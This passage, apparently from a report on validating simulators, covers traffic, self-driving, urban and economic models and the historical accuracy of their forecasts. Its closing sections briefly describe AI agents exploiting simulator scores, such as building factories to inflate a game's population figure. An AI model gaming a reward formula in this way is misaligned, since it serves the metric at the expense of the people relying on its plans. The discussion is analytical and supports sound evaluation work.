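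These examples fit the theory, but waves also grow and shrink without a controller. The road affects fuel use too, and the cameras covered an uphill stretch. Drivers could also choose when to use the controller. They had it on 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent the next day, partly because they had become more comfortable with it. If drivers tend to take over in bad traffic, inactive controllers will coincide with bad waves even if the controllers have no effect on the waves.

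Comparing the two days doesn't solve the problem, because the traffic also differed. The expected difference is also small. If 4 per cent of the vehicles on the road had been test cars, those rates of use would mean that 1.5 per cent of vehicles had active controllers on one day and 3.1 per cent on the other. A stronger design would switch all the controllers on or off in randomly chosen periods over many mornings, with pauses between periods to let earlier traffic waves clear.

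Simulation can also estimate, for comparison, what the traffic would have done without the test cars. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* describes an agent-based traffic simulation that the project used for evaluation. An effect calculated this way is only as reliable as the simulated drivers, so it couldn't serve as an independent check on a forecast made with similar ones.

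### Self-driving cars and recorded journeys

A self-driving car controls its own path, so developers can also test it on recordings of human driving. In open-loop scoring, the planner (the program that chooses the car's path) receives the camera images from a recorded journey and proposes a path at each moment. The usual score is the average distance between the proposed positions and the human driver's. The planner's choices never affect the next image. In closed-loop scoring, a simulator carries out each choice, and the planner makes its next choice from the resulting situation.

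The two scores can disagree because small errors add up. Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test its error stays small, because the recording puts the car back in the human driver's position each time. In a closed-loop test the car is a metre off course after ten seconds, and may face a view unlike anything in its training data. An open-loop score can also penalise good driving. For example, a planner scores worse if it brakes for a pedestrian a second earlier than the human did.

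Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained many driving networks and compared their open-loop error on recorded data with their driving performance in the CARLA simulator. Two networks with the same open-loop error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Better choices of test data and error measure made the open-loop scores much more informative. Because all the driving was simulated, the study doesn't show how either test relates to driving on real roads.

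NAVSIM, a benchmark by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), is a compromise between the two methods. The planner sees real camera images and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program then moves the car along that path on a simplified map, while everyone else moves as in the recording. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car stays a safe time away from a collision, and C measures comfort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A safe and comfortable path with progress of 0.8 scores 0.92. If the same path crosses the kerb, DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0, even if the car is only a few centimetres from where the human drove.

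Dauner and colleagues found that this score agreed better with closed-loop results than the distance from the human's path did. But it doesn't account for how other road users would react. If the car merges into a gap, a recorded driver may run into it even though the real driver would have slowed down. Four seconds is also too short for many small errors to build up.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, addressed the build-up of errors. They generated extra images showing what the cameras would have seen from slightly different positions, angles and speeds. The planner also has to continue from these, and the views closest to where its own path would have taken it count most. The resulting scores explained 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores (a correlation of 0.89), compared with 70 per cent (0.84) for the best earlier open-loop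 method, a useful but modest improvement. This too was a sim-to-sim test, because the closed-loop scores came from a simulator.

Evidence from real roads comes mainly from companies that operate driverless cars. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), researchers at Waymo, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other one. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo journeys with human driving and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent).

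The two results agree in direction, but the similarity of 82 and 85 per cent means little. The simulation covered fatal crashes that human drivers had already had in one city, so it couldn't reveal new kinds of crash that a driverless car might cause. The road data cover several cities, later software and mostly non-fatal crashes. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so 56.7 million miles are too few to test a forecast about deaths.

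### Whether simulated road users behave like real ones

A closed-loop test also needs other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who respond to the car. Those replayed from a recording ignore the car, while those controlled by a simple car-following rule can be too predictable. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares models that learn from data how road users behave. Each entry receives one second of real traffic and must generate 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds.

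The score estimates how probable the real outcome was, based on those 32 versions. It covers each road user's speed, distance from others, collisions and departures from the road, among other things. If a real car's speed at some moment falls in the same narrow range as 8 of the 32 simulated speeds, the estimated probability is 8/32, or 0.25 (before a small adjustment that avoids zeros). An entry scores badly if it generates the same wrong future 32 times, or if its futures vary so widely that few resemble what happened. This tests realism better than measuring the distance from a single recorded path, because a driver approaching a junction might reasonably turn or go straight on.

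Each recording of real traffic shows how people behaved around one particular car, but not what they would have done if that car had merged sooner or braked harder. Two simulators could score equally well on recorded traffic and still make different predictions about whether a driver would let a more assertive car into the lane. They might then rank a cautious planner and an assertive one in opposite orders. Testing these predictions requires recordings of people reacting to both planners in similar situations on real roads.

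## The forecasting record of urban and transport models

Planners have used computer models of cities for more than half a century, and many of the models' forecasts about roads, railways and neighbourhoods are old enough to check against what happened. An agent that learns to plan a city has to practise on models of this kind, so we can use the models' record to judge how far to trust the agent's score.

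### From households to traffic

The four-step travel model divides a region into zones and calculates a typical day's traffic. The first step, trip generation, estimates how many trips start and end in each zone from its households, cars and jobs. The second, trip distribution, connects the starts to the ends. In the common "gravity" version, the number of trips from zone i to zone j is

T_ij = P_i × A_j f(c_ij) / Σ A_k f(c_ik), summed over all destinations k.

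P_i is the number of trips that start in zone i, A_j is the attraction of zone j (its jobs, for example), and f is a weight that falls as the cost of travel, c_ij, rises. Suppose 1,000 people leave a suburb for work each morning. They can go to a centre with 3,000 jobs and a weight of 0.2, or to a nearby business park with 1,000 jobs and a weight of 0.6. Multiplying jobs by weight gives 600 for both destinations, so each gets 500 trips.

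The third step, mode choice, divides the trips between cars, buses and other means of travel. If U measures how attractive an option is, given its time and cost, the usual logit formula gives the bus a share of e^U_bus / (e^U_bus + e^U_car). A bus that scores one unit less than the car gets 27 per cent, or 134 of the 500 trips to the centre. The last step, assignment, assigns the cars to routes, usually so that no driver could save time by changing route. *Empirical study of daily link traffic volume forecasting* cites a comparison in Barcelona in which this equilibrium rule was valid in every case, while a simpler rule that sends all trips between two zones along one route was unacceptable.

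Land-use models such as UrbanSim predict the locations of homes and jobs, which travel models take as given. *Assessing and integrating uncertainty into land-use forecasting* (Ševčíková, Simonson and Jensen, 2015) describes the version of UrbanSim used by the Seattle region's planning agency. A separate economic forecast sets the region's total households and jobs. Each simulated year, UrbanSim adds or removes households and jobs to match these totals, picks some existing ones to move, and uses a logit formula to place the new and moving ones in buildings. Simulated developers choose what to build according to expected sale prices, and a statistical formula updates the price of each plot from its features. Every few years, a travel model recalculates how easy each place is to reach.

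### Road forecasts and traffic counts

The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), also called NCHRP Report 934, is the largest known check of road traffic forecasts. It compared forecasts for 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe with traffic counts taken after the projects opened. The counts averaged about 6 per cent below the forecasts. The mean absolute deviation, which ignores the direction of each error, was 17 per cent, and 90 per cent of the counts were between 38 per cent below the forecast and 37 per cent above it.

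The economy explains most of the average shortfall. Many of the projects opened during or after the recession of 2008, and the median count was 3 per cent lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year. A road that opened with unemployment at 9.5 per cent would therefore have a count about 15 per cent lower than one with the same forecast that opened at 4.5 per cent. After adjustment for the extra unemployment, the counts are on average 1 per cent above the forecasts, but the spread of errors is no narrower.

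Forecasts were more accurate for busy roads. On stretches with at least 60,000 vehicles a day, the mean absolute deviation was 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for all stretches. Travel models were more accurate than extending the trend of past counts (17 per cent against 22), and recent forecasts were more accurate than old ones. These comparisons are less clear-cut because the kinds of project also differed. The recent records include more resurfacing and other routine work, and traffic is easier to predict after such projects. The National Academies researchers say the best way to compare methods would be to have each one forecast traffic on the same roads.

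They also found that 95 per cent of the forecasts were "accurate to within half of a lane". For each stretch of road, they compared the number of lanes needed for the forecast traffic with the number needed to give the actual traffic the same quality of service. The actual traffic needed more lanes than the forecast traffic in 1 per cent of cases and fewer in 4 per cent.

This test is sensible because it depends on whether a better forecast would have changed the decision. Forecasts for quiet roads pass it easily, because these roads need one lane in each direction whether they carry 2,000 vehicles a day or 4,000. For a toll road, the same error would halve or double the income. The South Bay Expressway in San Diego opened just before the recession with long-term forecasts that seem to have been reasonable. Traffic was low at first, and the operator raised the tolls, which drove away more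 drivers. The company went bankrupt in 2010.

### Wrong inputs and wrong rules

A forecast can fail because the model received wrong inputs or because its rules are wrong. Suppose the centre in the earlier example ends up with only 1,500 jobs. Its pull falls to 300, and the model, given the right number of jobs, would predict 333 trips to the centre instead of 500. If the traffic count is also 333, the error came from the job forecast. If the count is 200, something else is wrong too, perhaps the weight f.

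The National Academies team applied this method to six large projects. They replaced the forecast values of population, employment, fuel prices and other inputs with the actual values, then recalculated the traffic. They reran the original model where it was still available, and otherwise used standard estimates of how strongly traffic responds to each input. The table shows how far traffic counts were from the forecasts for the five projects with enough records.

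| Project | Original difference (%) | Difference after corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastown Road Extension, Ohio | −43 | −28 |
| Indian Street Bridge, Florida | −60 | −56 |
| Central Artery Tunnel, Boston | −16 | −10 |
| Cynthiana Bypass, Kentucky | −27 | −8 |
| US-41, Wisconsin | −5 | −6 |

The researchers conclude that the corrections removed most of the error in four of these five cases, but their figures support this only for Cynthiana, where the forecasters had expected far too much traffic from outside the area. In Ohio and Boston, nearly two-thirds of the error remained.

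The error that remains after these corrections may not come from the model's rules, because the team could correct only the inputs it could identify and measure. Its National Academies presentation calls the rest "remaining unknown error". A small error doesn't prove that the rules are right, either. On US-41, correcting the population brought the forecast slightly closer to the count, but correcting the fuel price then pushed it further away. The team's explanation is that fuel prices hardly affected traffic there because drivers had no good alternative to the car. If so, the original forecast was close partly because two mistakes cancelled out.

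Errors accumulate when one model supplies the inputs of another. *Verifying the Accuracy of Land Use Models* (Rodier, 2005) describes an earlier test of the travel model for Sacramento, California, over nine years. The model overestimated the distance driven by 5.7 per cent and the hours of delay by 17.1 per cent. Errors in the land-use projections roughly doubled these overestimates.

### Why rail forecasts were too high

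*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 183 road projects and 27 rail projects in 14 countries. Road traffic was on average 9.5 per cent above forecast, and half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20 per cent. Rail passenger numbers were on average 51 per cent below forecast, or 40 per cent including two German lines treated as outliers. In Bangkok, planners forecast two and a half times as many passengers as the Skytrain attracted, and built platforms too long for the trains that now run.

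Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest uncertainty should produce errors in both directions, as it did for roads. More than nine in ten of the rail forecasts were too high, which they take as a sign of intent. Rail promoters usually have to compete harder for public money, so they gain more from an inflated forecast. The researchers also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects from managers and other studies. Deliberate exaggeration was the second most common explanation for rail and not a leading one for roads. This is suggestive, but the explanations are opinions given afterwards, and the researchers acknowledge that people's accounts of their actions are often unreliable.

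Forecasts can also be too high without anyone being dishonest. Planners who concentrate on the details of their own project tend to forget how similar projects turned out. Selection also makes the forecasts for chosen projects too high, through the optimizer's curse described earlier. If three equally good rail proposals have forecasts with independent errors of 40 per cent (one standard deviation), and a government builds the one with the highest forecast, that forecast will be about 34 per cent too high on average. The average rail forecast in the study was 106 per cent above actual ridership, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

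The remedy for inaccurate forecasts depends on their cause. For planners who want an accurate forecast, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects instead of the details of the new one. *Estimating the uncertainty of traffic forecasts from their historical accuracy* (Hoque, Erhardt and colleagues, 2021) uses the errors of old road forecasts to put a range around new ones. Better statistics won't help if promoters want a high forecast, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues also call for independent review and published forecasts. A company that chooses the simulator for testing its own agent has a similar incentive, so the same precautions make sense.

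Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement in forecast accuracy over the 30 years they studied. The average error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3 to 55 per cent between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. Forecasters had calibrated their models on years when the oil crises reduced traffic, and assumed that the lower demand would last. *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that public transport forecasts in the United States had been improving but still differed substantially from actual results.

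### Matching the level and missing the change

Most districts change slowly, so a model can predict their future population well even if it includes nothing about why they grow or shrink. The table gives invented household counts for five districts.

| District | 2010 | 2020, actual | 2020, model | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | +100 | +200 |
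| B | 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,200 | −100 | +200 |
| C | 4,000 | 4,300 | 3,900 | +300 | −100 |
| D | 6,000 | 5,900 | 6,300 | −100 | +300 |
| E | 8,000 | 8,400 | 8,000 | +400 | 0 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual numbers for 2020 is 0.99, and the model predicts the region's total exactly. But it predicts growth in the wrong districts, so the correlation between the predicted and actual changes is −0.88, and using the model to decide where to build schools would be worse than guessing.

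A forecast that nothing changes exposes the problem. If planners simply reuse the 2010 numbers, they are wrong by 200 households per district on average, compared with 320 for the model. Forecasters express such a comparison as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error).

Here the score is 1 − 320/200 = −0.6. A positive score means the model forecasts better than the old census alone, and a negative score means it forecasts worse. In a growing region, a fairer baseline might increase every district's old census figure by the same percentage.

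A model that predicts change well may still be wrong about how a place responds to an intervention such as a new railway. A district may have grown because of the railway or because a factory opened nearby, and the growth figure is the same in both cases. Traffic counts on a new road have the same limitation, because they record how many vehicles came, but nobody can count the traffic the area would have had without the road.

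### Backcasts in three American regions

In an early backcast, Paul Waddell, who led the development of UrbanSim, used it to simulate Eugene-Springfield, Oregon, from 1980 to 1994. According to Rodier, the model explained 45 to 64 per cent of the variation in population, jobs, land value and floor space between small grid cells, and 64 to 88 per cent between larger zones. The fit is better for larger zones because a household placed in the wrong cell may still be in the right zone. These figures describe 1994 levels, so without a no-change baseline we cannot tell how much of the fit came from the model and how much from the 1980 data.

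Rodier tested MEPLAN, a model that combines land use and travel, on the Sacramento region. She started it with data for 1990, gave it the region's actual growth and road changes, and compared the result with data for 2000. The model put too many homes and jobs on cheap land at the edge of the region. It underestimated car trips in the morning peak by 11 per cent and the distance driven by 3 per cent. It overestimated public transport's share of trips by 39 per cent and cycling's share by 105 per cent.

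The test was less independent than a backcast should be, because developers had already calibrated this version of MEPLAN to 2000. The "observed" travel figures also came from MEPLAN, since Rodier had no traffic counts for that year. The travel errors are therefore differences between two runs of the same model, and the errors against real traffic could be larger or smaller.

Rodier also tried to test a response: how much extra driving the new roads had caused. She ran the model again with the 1990 roads. Driving in the forecast with the new roads, F₁, was 4.38 per cent higher than in the forecast with the old ones, F₂. To estimate the real effect, she compared the observed driving, O, with F₂ after correcting it for the model's error, e = (F₁ − O)/O. The result was 4.46 per cent, which looks like excellent agreement. But the correction makes agreement almost certain, because

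O / (F₂(1 − e)) = (F₁ / F₂) / (1 − e²).

With an error of −2.7 per cent, 1 − e² is 0.9993, so the estimate of the real effect is the model's own prediction with a tiny adjustment. As long as the model's total was about right, the estimate would be close to 4.4 per cent whatever the new roads had really done. To test the response, researchers would need outside evidence, such as traffic in similar places that built no new roads.

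Rodier concludes from these errors that planners should use such models to rank alternatives rather than to predict exact amounts, as long as the model doesn't favour particular kinds of transport. That condition matters in Sacramento because a model that overestimates public transport and cycling while underestimating driving may well rank a rail line too high against a road.

In the most recent of these backcasts, *How well do urban models predict the future of cities?*, the company that develops UrbanSim simulated the Kansas City region from 2010 to 2020. Across census tracts, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.974 for the number of households and 0.734 for the change in that number. To its credit, the company reports both figures and warns that the first is high partly because many areas hardly changed. It also left out the local correction factors that modellers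 often use to hide errors district by district.

A correlation of 0.734 means the predictions account for about 54 per cent of the variation in change, a good result for small areas over ten years. The correlation doesn't show whether the predicted changes were the right size. The company also reports no comparison with a simple baseline, such as continuing each tract's earlier trend. It plans to use the same test to choose between versions of the model, and each choice will make the 2020 census a less independent check.

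In the Seattle region, Ševčíková and colleagues used a backcast to estimate the uncertainty of a forecast. They compared UrbanSim's results with real data for 2006, 2008 and 2010, measured the errors and how fast they grew, and extended that growth to 2040. They estimated a 95 per cent range of roughly 8,100 to 12,100 for a zone forecast to have 10,000 households, and roughly 6,300 to 14,600 for a zone forecast to have 10,000 jobs. Running the simulation six times with different random numbers made little difference to the ranges in most zones, because most of the uncertainty comes from other sources. The ranges don't include uncertainty about the region's total growth, which the researchers took as given.

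### The quarrel over large models

In 1973, the planning scholar Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", an attack on the city models of the 1960s. He argued that they had achieved none of their goals and that there was little reason to expect better. He thought that for every purpose modellers gave, planners could either learn more for less money by another method or ask a more useful question. He also objected that the models needed enormous amounts of data and were too complicated for anyone to see which assumptions produced the results.

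The later record answers only part of this. Travel models were more accurate than trends in traffic counts, but the two were tested on different roads, and a difference of five percentage points may not justify a large model for every project. Most published land-use backcasts leave out the cheap alternative Lee had in mind. *Large-Scale Urban Modeling* (1979), a reply from the period, defended urban models limited to one sector of the city. Road forecasting fits that description better than models of a whole city do.

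The fiercest dispute concerned *Urban Dynamics*, a 1969 book by the engineer Jay Forrester. His model tracks stocks of housing, businesses and people, and each stock affects how fast the others grow or shrink. As buildings age, poorer residents crowd into the old housing while the old business premises hold fewer jobs. The model's results therefore favoured demolishing surplus housing to make room for new firms. This is a response prediction, and if it were wrong, people would lose their homes. *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, an article in *Reason* magazine, complained that Forrester had taken his method from engineering and deliberately did without social science data.

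The US housing department paid $210,000 for a two-year attempt to validate the model. Alfeld, who ran the programme at MIT, gives a participant's account in *Urban dynamics*, a 1995 retrospective. His team adjusted a few parameters until the model reproduced the growth of Lowell, Massachusetts, but had almost no data on the city's past housing and employment to check the rest of the model's output. The department's expert committee refused to accept relationships that no published data supported, and the department rejected the work.

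Alfeld replies that the model was still useful because it convinced Lowell's leaders that land for employers was scarce. The school board therefore turned down a cheap factory building, and a company moved 1,000 jobs into it. He admits that nobody could separate the model's influence from everything else happening in Lowell. The story shows that a model can help people agree on a plan, but not that its predictions are right. Few researchers have tried to test those predictions. In *Slum dynamics*, Bartelet counts only two papers that evaluated the model in 35 years of the field's main journal, and neither tested it thoroughly. When *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* compared the model with cities in the United States and the developing world, the results cast doubt on its structure and assumptions.

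### Agents that leave the familiar range

Nearly all of this evidence comes from modest changes to existing places, such as a resurfaced road, a new bridge or ten years of ordinary growth. The road building in Rodier's test increased the region's lane miles by 3.8 per cent. An agent that gets its reward from a city model may make much larger changes, such as closing half of the streets or making every bus free, if that plan gets the highest score. The same is true of agents in city-building games, which some researchers use as benchmarks.

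Models that make similar predictions for small changes can make very different ones for large changes. Suppose 1,000 people a day take a bus at a fare of $2.00, and about 970 do when the fare rises to $2.20. One model assumes that each 10-cent increase loses 15 passengers, and predicts 970. Another assumes that a 1 per cent increase always loses about 0.3 per cent of passengers, and predicts 972. The difference is too small to detect in passenger counts. At a fare of 10 cents, the first model predicts 1,285 passengers and the second 2,456.

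If the city values each additional passenger at $1.50, the passengers gained by cutting the fare to 10 cents are worth about $430 a day in the first model, against about $1,870 in lost fares. In the second, they are worth about $2,180, against $1,750 in lost fares. Only an agent trained in the second model would therefore recommend the cut, although both models have the same record of accurate forecasts. The Lucas critique applies here too, because passengers may move house or sell their cars once the bus is almost free. To find out which model is closer to the truth, the city would have to try much lower fares on some of its routes.

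## Economic and city simulators: matching known patterns and predicting responses

Most travel and land-use models use fixed rules for how people behave, so they can't show how people would adapt to something new. Some economic simulators replace these rules with agents that learn or reason. Researchers hope to test taxes and other public policies in these simulators before governments adopt them.

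### A planner and workers that both learn

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates a small economy in which four workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, which determines how much each earns per house. A run covers ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the program later divides the revenue equally among the workers.

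The workers and the planner all use reinforcement learning. A worker's reward rises with its after-tax income and falls with its effort. The planner's reward is the economy's total income multiplied by an equality index, which is highest when everyone has the same income. Training is unstable because each side's learning changes the other's task, so the researchers trained the workers under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

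The planner's taxes scored 16 per cent higher than those from the Saez formula, a standard result of tax theory that calculates rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. A revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) reports a lead of 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten.

To check the method, Zheng and colleagues also ran a simpler economy of 100 workers who each choose their hours once. The Saez formula gives the best possible taxes for this economy, and the planner learned almost the same ones. This verifies the method but does not validate it against real economies, because Zheng and colleagues used no outside data. They say that their results are not ready for use as public policy.

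### A city of language models

*SimCity* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation with up to 1,000 households. Each month, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) receives a text about a household's age, job, money and rent, along with current prices and vacancies. It decides what the household buys, where it works and lives, and whether it saves or borrows. Language models also run the firms and the government. The central bank follows a formula that raises interest rates when inflation or output is high.

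The households' ages and starting money come from American census data, and the materials each industry needs come from international statistics. But Feng and colleagues didn't calibrate the simulation's output to any real economy, and they say that it doesn't predict reality. They validated it against stylised facts, patterns that economists have found in many countries and periods. Examples are the Phillips curve (inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is low) and Engel's law (richer households spend a smaller share of their income on food). The simulation reproduced all six patterns on their checklist, and the main ones also appeared in repeated runs and with the newer model GPT-5.

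Such a checklist can expose a bad simulator, such as one in which people buy more of everything as prices rise. Passing is weaker evidence, partly because the program's rules can produce a pattern almost automatically. In SimCity, every household must spend a minimum amount on essential goods. If that minimum is $300 of food, it takes 30 per cent of an income of $1,000 but only 10 per cent of an income of $3,000, however the language model allocates the rest.

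The same is true of one of the tests that Feng and colleagues ran on new events. Halfway through a simulation, they changed every job that needed physical labour so that it needed computing skills instead. The incomes of people with the two kinds of skill then diverged. This is sensible but follows almost directly from the change, and the researchers didn't compare the size of the gap with any real case of automation.

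### One pattern, two responses to a tax

Different causes can also produce the same pattern. Suppose that in a real town without income tax, people who earn $10 an hour work 30 hours a week and people who earn $20 work 40. Two simulators reproduce these figures exactly. In the first, people choose their hours and work more when their hourly wage is higher. In the second, employers set the hours and make them longer for better-paid jobs.

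The town then introduces a 25 per cent tax on wages. In the first simulator, people who earn $20 an hour now keep $15. If their hours follow the same curve as before, they work 35.5 hours a week instead of 40, and each person pays about $177 a week in tax. In the second simulator, they still work 40 hours and pay $200. Data from before the tax can't show which forecast is right, no matter how many towns show the same pattern.

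Language models raise a further doubt, because their training text includes economics textbooks. A model playing a household may cut back on cars before food because it has learned how people behave, or because its training text described food as a necessity. The difference doesn't matter in some uses, but it means that matching a famous pattern is not independent evidence that the simulation is realistic. Repeating the test with GPT-5 doesn't help much, since it was presumably trained on the same books. *Position* (2026) notes that language-model agents reproduce the broad findings of classic economic experiments, but the same doubt applies to those results. Surveys or experiments carried out after the model's training ended would provide better evidence.

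### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that even a model with an excellent forecasting record may be useless for comparing public policies. People's decisions depend on what they expect to happen, so a relationship that economists measure under one policy reflects people's expectations under that policy. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the relationship.

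One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new machines. Suppose a machine costs $100 and, at the rates Lucas used, interest is 14 per cent a year and the machine loses 15 per cent of its value a year. A firm that buys a machine and sells it a year later pays $114 including interest and gets $85 back, so a year's use costs $29.

Now suppose the government introduces a permanent credit of 10 per cent. The firm pays $90 for a machine, or $102.60 with interest. New machines will still cost $90 next year, so the firm can then sell its used one for only $76.50. A year's use therefore costs $26.10, $2.90 less than before. If firms respond by buying 29 more machines, economists may conclude that a 10 per cent credit increases purchases by 29 machines.

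The government later replaces the permanent credit with a temporary one, which lasts one year and has a one-in-five chance of starting after any year without it. In a year without the credit, firms expect to sell a used machine for $83.30, because a credit may soon lower its value, so a year's use costs $30.70. In a year with the credit, they pay $102.60 and expect to sell for $85 because the credit will have ended, so a year's use costs $17.60. The credit therefore lowers the cost of a year's use by $13.10, and firms buy 131 more machines, at the same rate of 10 per dollar. The old estimate of 29 was accurate for a permanent credit but is too small by a factor of about 4.5 for a temporary one. Lucas obtained the same factor and thought it would be somewhat smaller if firms adjusted more slowly.

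He made a similar argument about the Phillips curve. Suppose firms produce more only when prices are higher than they expected. Past data will then show output rising with inflation. But if a government raises inflation permanently, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears. A simulator could reproduce the historical curve perfectly and still mispredict the effect of that policy.

The critique gives no estimate of how large the error will be. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument that some changes are so modest that the public would take a long time to notice them, so the old relationships should still hold. Some models that leave out expectations have stayed fairly stable over the years. Lucas thought that economists could estimate the effects of a tax rule well if it was stable and everyone understood it. His objection is strongest for large,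 unfamiliar changes, which a learned planner may well propose.

### Whether agents that adapt solve the problem

Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers learn new behaviour when the taxes change. Some workers did learn to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax, which nobody had programmed them to do. For example, with a rate of 40 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent on the rest, a worker who earns 200 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 400 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 70.

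The workers also affected one another. When the tax on the highest earner's top income rose, that worker bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers' incomes fell even though the tax didn't apply to them. The Saez formula doesn't account for such effects because it treats people's responses as independent. They are a good reason to simulate an economy instead of relying on the formula alone.

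However, the workers adapt according to preferences that the researchers chose. In the simpler economy, a worker who earns ν per hour and pays tax at a flat rate t gets the most from working

l = ((1 − t)ν / (cδ))^(1/(δ − 1)) hours,

where c and δ describe how quickly extra work becomes unpleasant. (This ignores the 1 per cent of a worker's own tax that comes back as its share of the revenue.) Zheng and colleagues set δ to 3.5, so raising the tax from 20 to 40 per cent reduces hours by 11 per cent. If they had set it to 2, hours would fall by 25 per cent. Workers adapt perfectly in both cases, but only data on real people could show which response is closer to the truth.

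The workers can also adapt only in ways that the program allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the learned taxes rank first only if people don't respond in ways outside the model, and that the ranking depends on how the researchers measure welfare. Real taxpayers can move abroad or hide income, and if a few rich people left, a gain in revenue could become a loss.

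*LLM Economist* (2025) uses language models as workers, each with an invented biography, and lets them vote on who sets the taxes. The Lucas critique concerns whether a model correctly predicts how people respond to new rules. The paper says voting mitigates this critique because the rules can change along with the economy, but that doesn't make the predictions more accurate. The language models' preferences may also differ from people's. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that such agents are less averse to losses than people are and give less weight to future rewards, so they would probably give poor forecasts of how a tax on savings affects saving.

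### Comparisons with real people and real economies

Zheng and colleagues tested their taxes on people in 2020. Americans recruited online played the house-building game in groups of four and earned real money, up to $10 of which depended on how well they did. Each group played under different tax systems in random order. A learned tax schedule and the Saez taxes scored about the same on the product of equality and income. The learned schedule beat all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players.

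The test with human players does not show that the 16 per cent lead disappeared, because the one fixed schedule the researchers picked for it had only roughly matched the Saez taxes in simulation as well. They had also changed the game by removing trading and making everything except building effortless. They left out 14 of 125 games in which total income was very low, mainly to exclude players with technical problems. Since income is part of the score, this could also hide cases in which a tax discouraged people from working.

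The players often blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the lack of trading was partly responsible. The experiment is useful evidence about how players respond to a tax, but only within a five-minute game.

Simulators can also be tested on forecasts. In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of Austria, in which millions of simulated people and firms follow fixed rules. They tested it on periods they hadn't used to fit it, and it predicted figures such as economic growth about as well as economists' standard models did. Forecasting is much harder than reproducing a checklist of patterns because the model has to get the amounts and the timing right. But it still mainly tests level prediction. Lucas observed that forecasters keep adjusting their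 equations to recent errors, so they can predict next year well without knowing how people would respond to a new public policy.

*Position* describes a simulation of 8.4 million agents in a digital copy of New York City that models whether they take part in the workforce. Its developers compared the totals with census and labour statistics. Matching those statistics is a sensible first requirement, but it doesn't show whether the simulation can predict who would stop working if childcare became more expensive. *Position* recommends using such simulations alongside existing methods to generate and test hypotheses.

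In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers, the model would get 68 per cent right. These answers couldn't have been in the model's training data, so this is better evidence than a match with a textbook pattern.

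Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments with both groups. The real participants reproduced the original finding in four of them but not the fifth, and so did the simulated participants. These experiments do test responses, but there are only five, and they measured what people say or choose in a short study, whereas a new tax may change people's work and savings over many years.

Most simulations of this kind have had much weaker tests. In a 2025 review, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that many researchers had relied on whether the simulated behaviour seemed believable. But the trials with simulated customers showed that people can find a simulated user convincing even when testing with it produces the wrong success rate.

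### City-building games as benchmarks

Micropolis is the open-source version of the original SimCity (1989). *Using Fractal Neural Networks to Play SimCity 1* (2020) trained reinforcement learning agents on it. In February 2026, Andrew Dunn launched Hallucinating Splines, a website where language models act as mayors. They receive the map, budget and demand for new buildings, then lay out zones, roads and power lines and set the tax rate. By June, the site listed nearly 1,500 cities.

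The game's idea of a good city is a formula. According to Hallucinating Splines' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program adds up seven problems, such as crime, pollution, traffic and taxes, and calculates

score = 4 × (250 − sum of problems / 3).

It then applies penalties, for example for underfunded police, and averages the result with the previous score. The tax problem is ten times the tax rate, so each extra percentage point of tax directly lowers the score by about 13 points out of 1,000. The game also shows the mayor's approval, but this adds no information because each of 100 simulated voters approves if the score is higher than a random number.

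Other rules are equally simple. The simulator caps citywide demand for housing once the residential population passes 500, unless the city has a stadium, and land is worth more near the city centre. The displayed population counts each unit of shops or industry as eight units of housing, so an agent trying to increase that figure may build factories where a real city would need homes.

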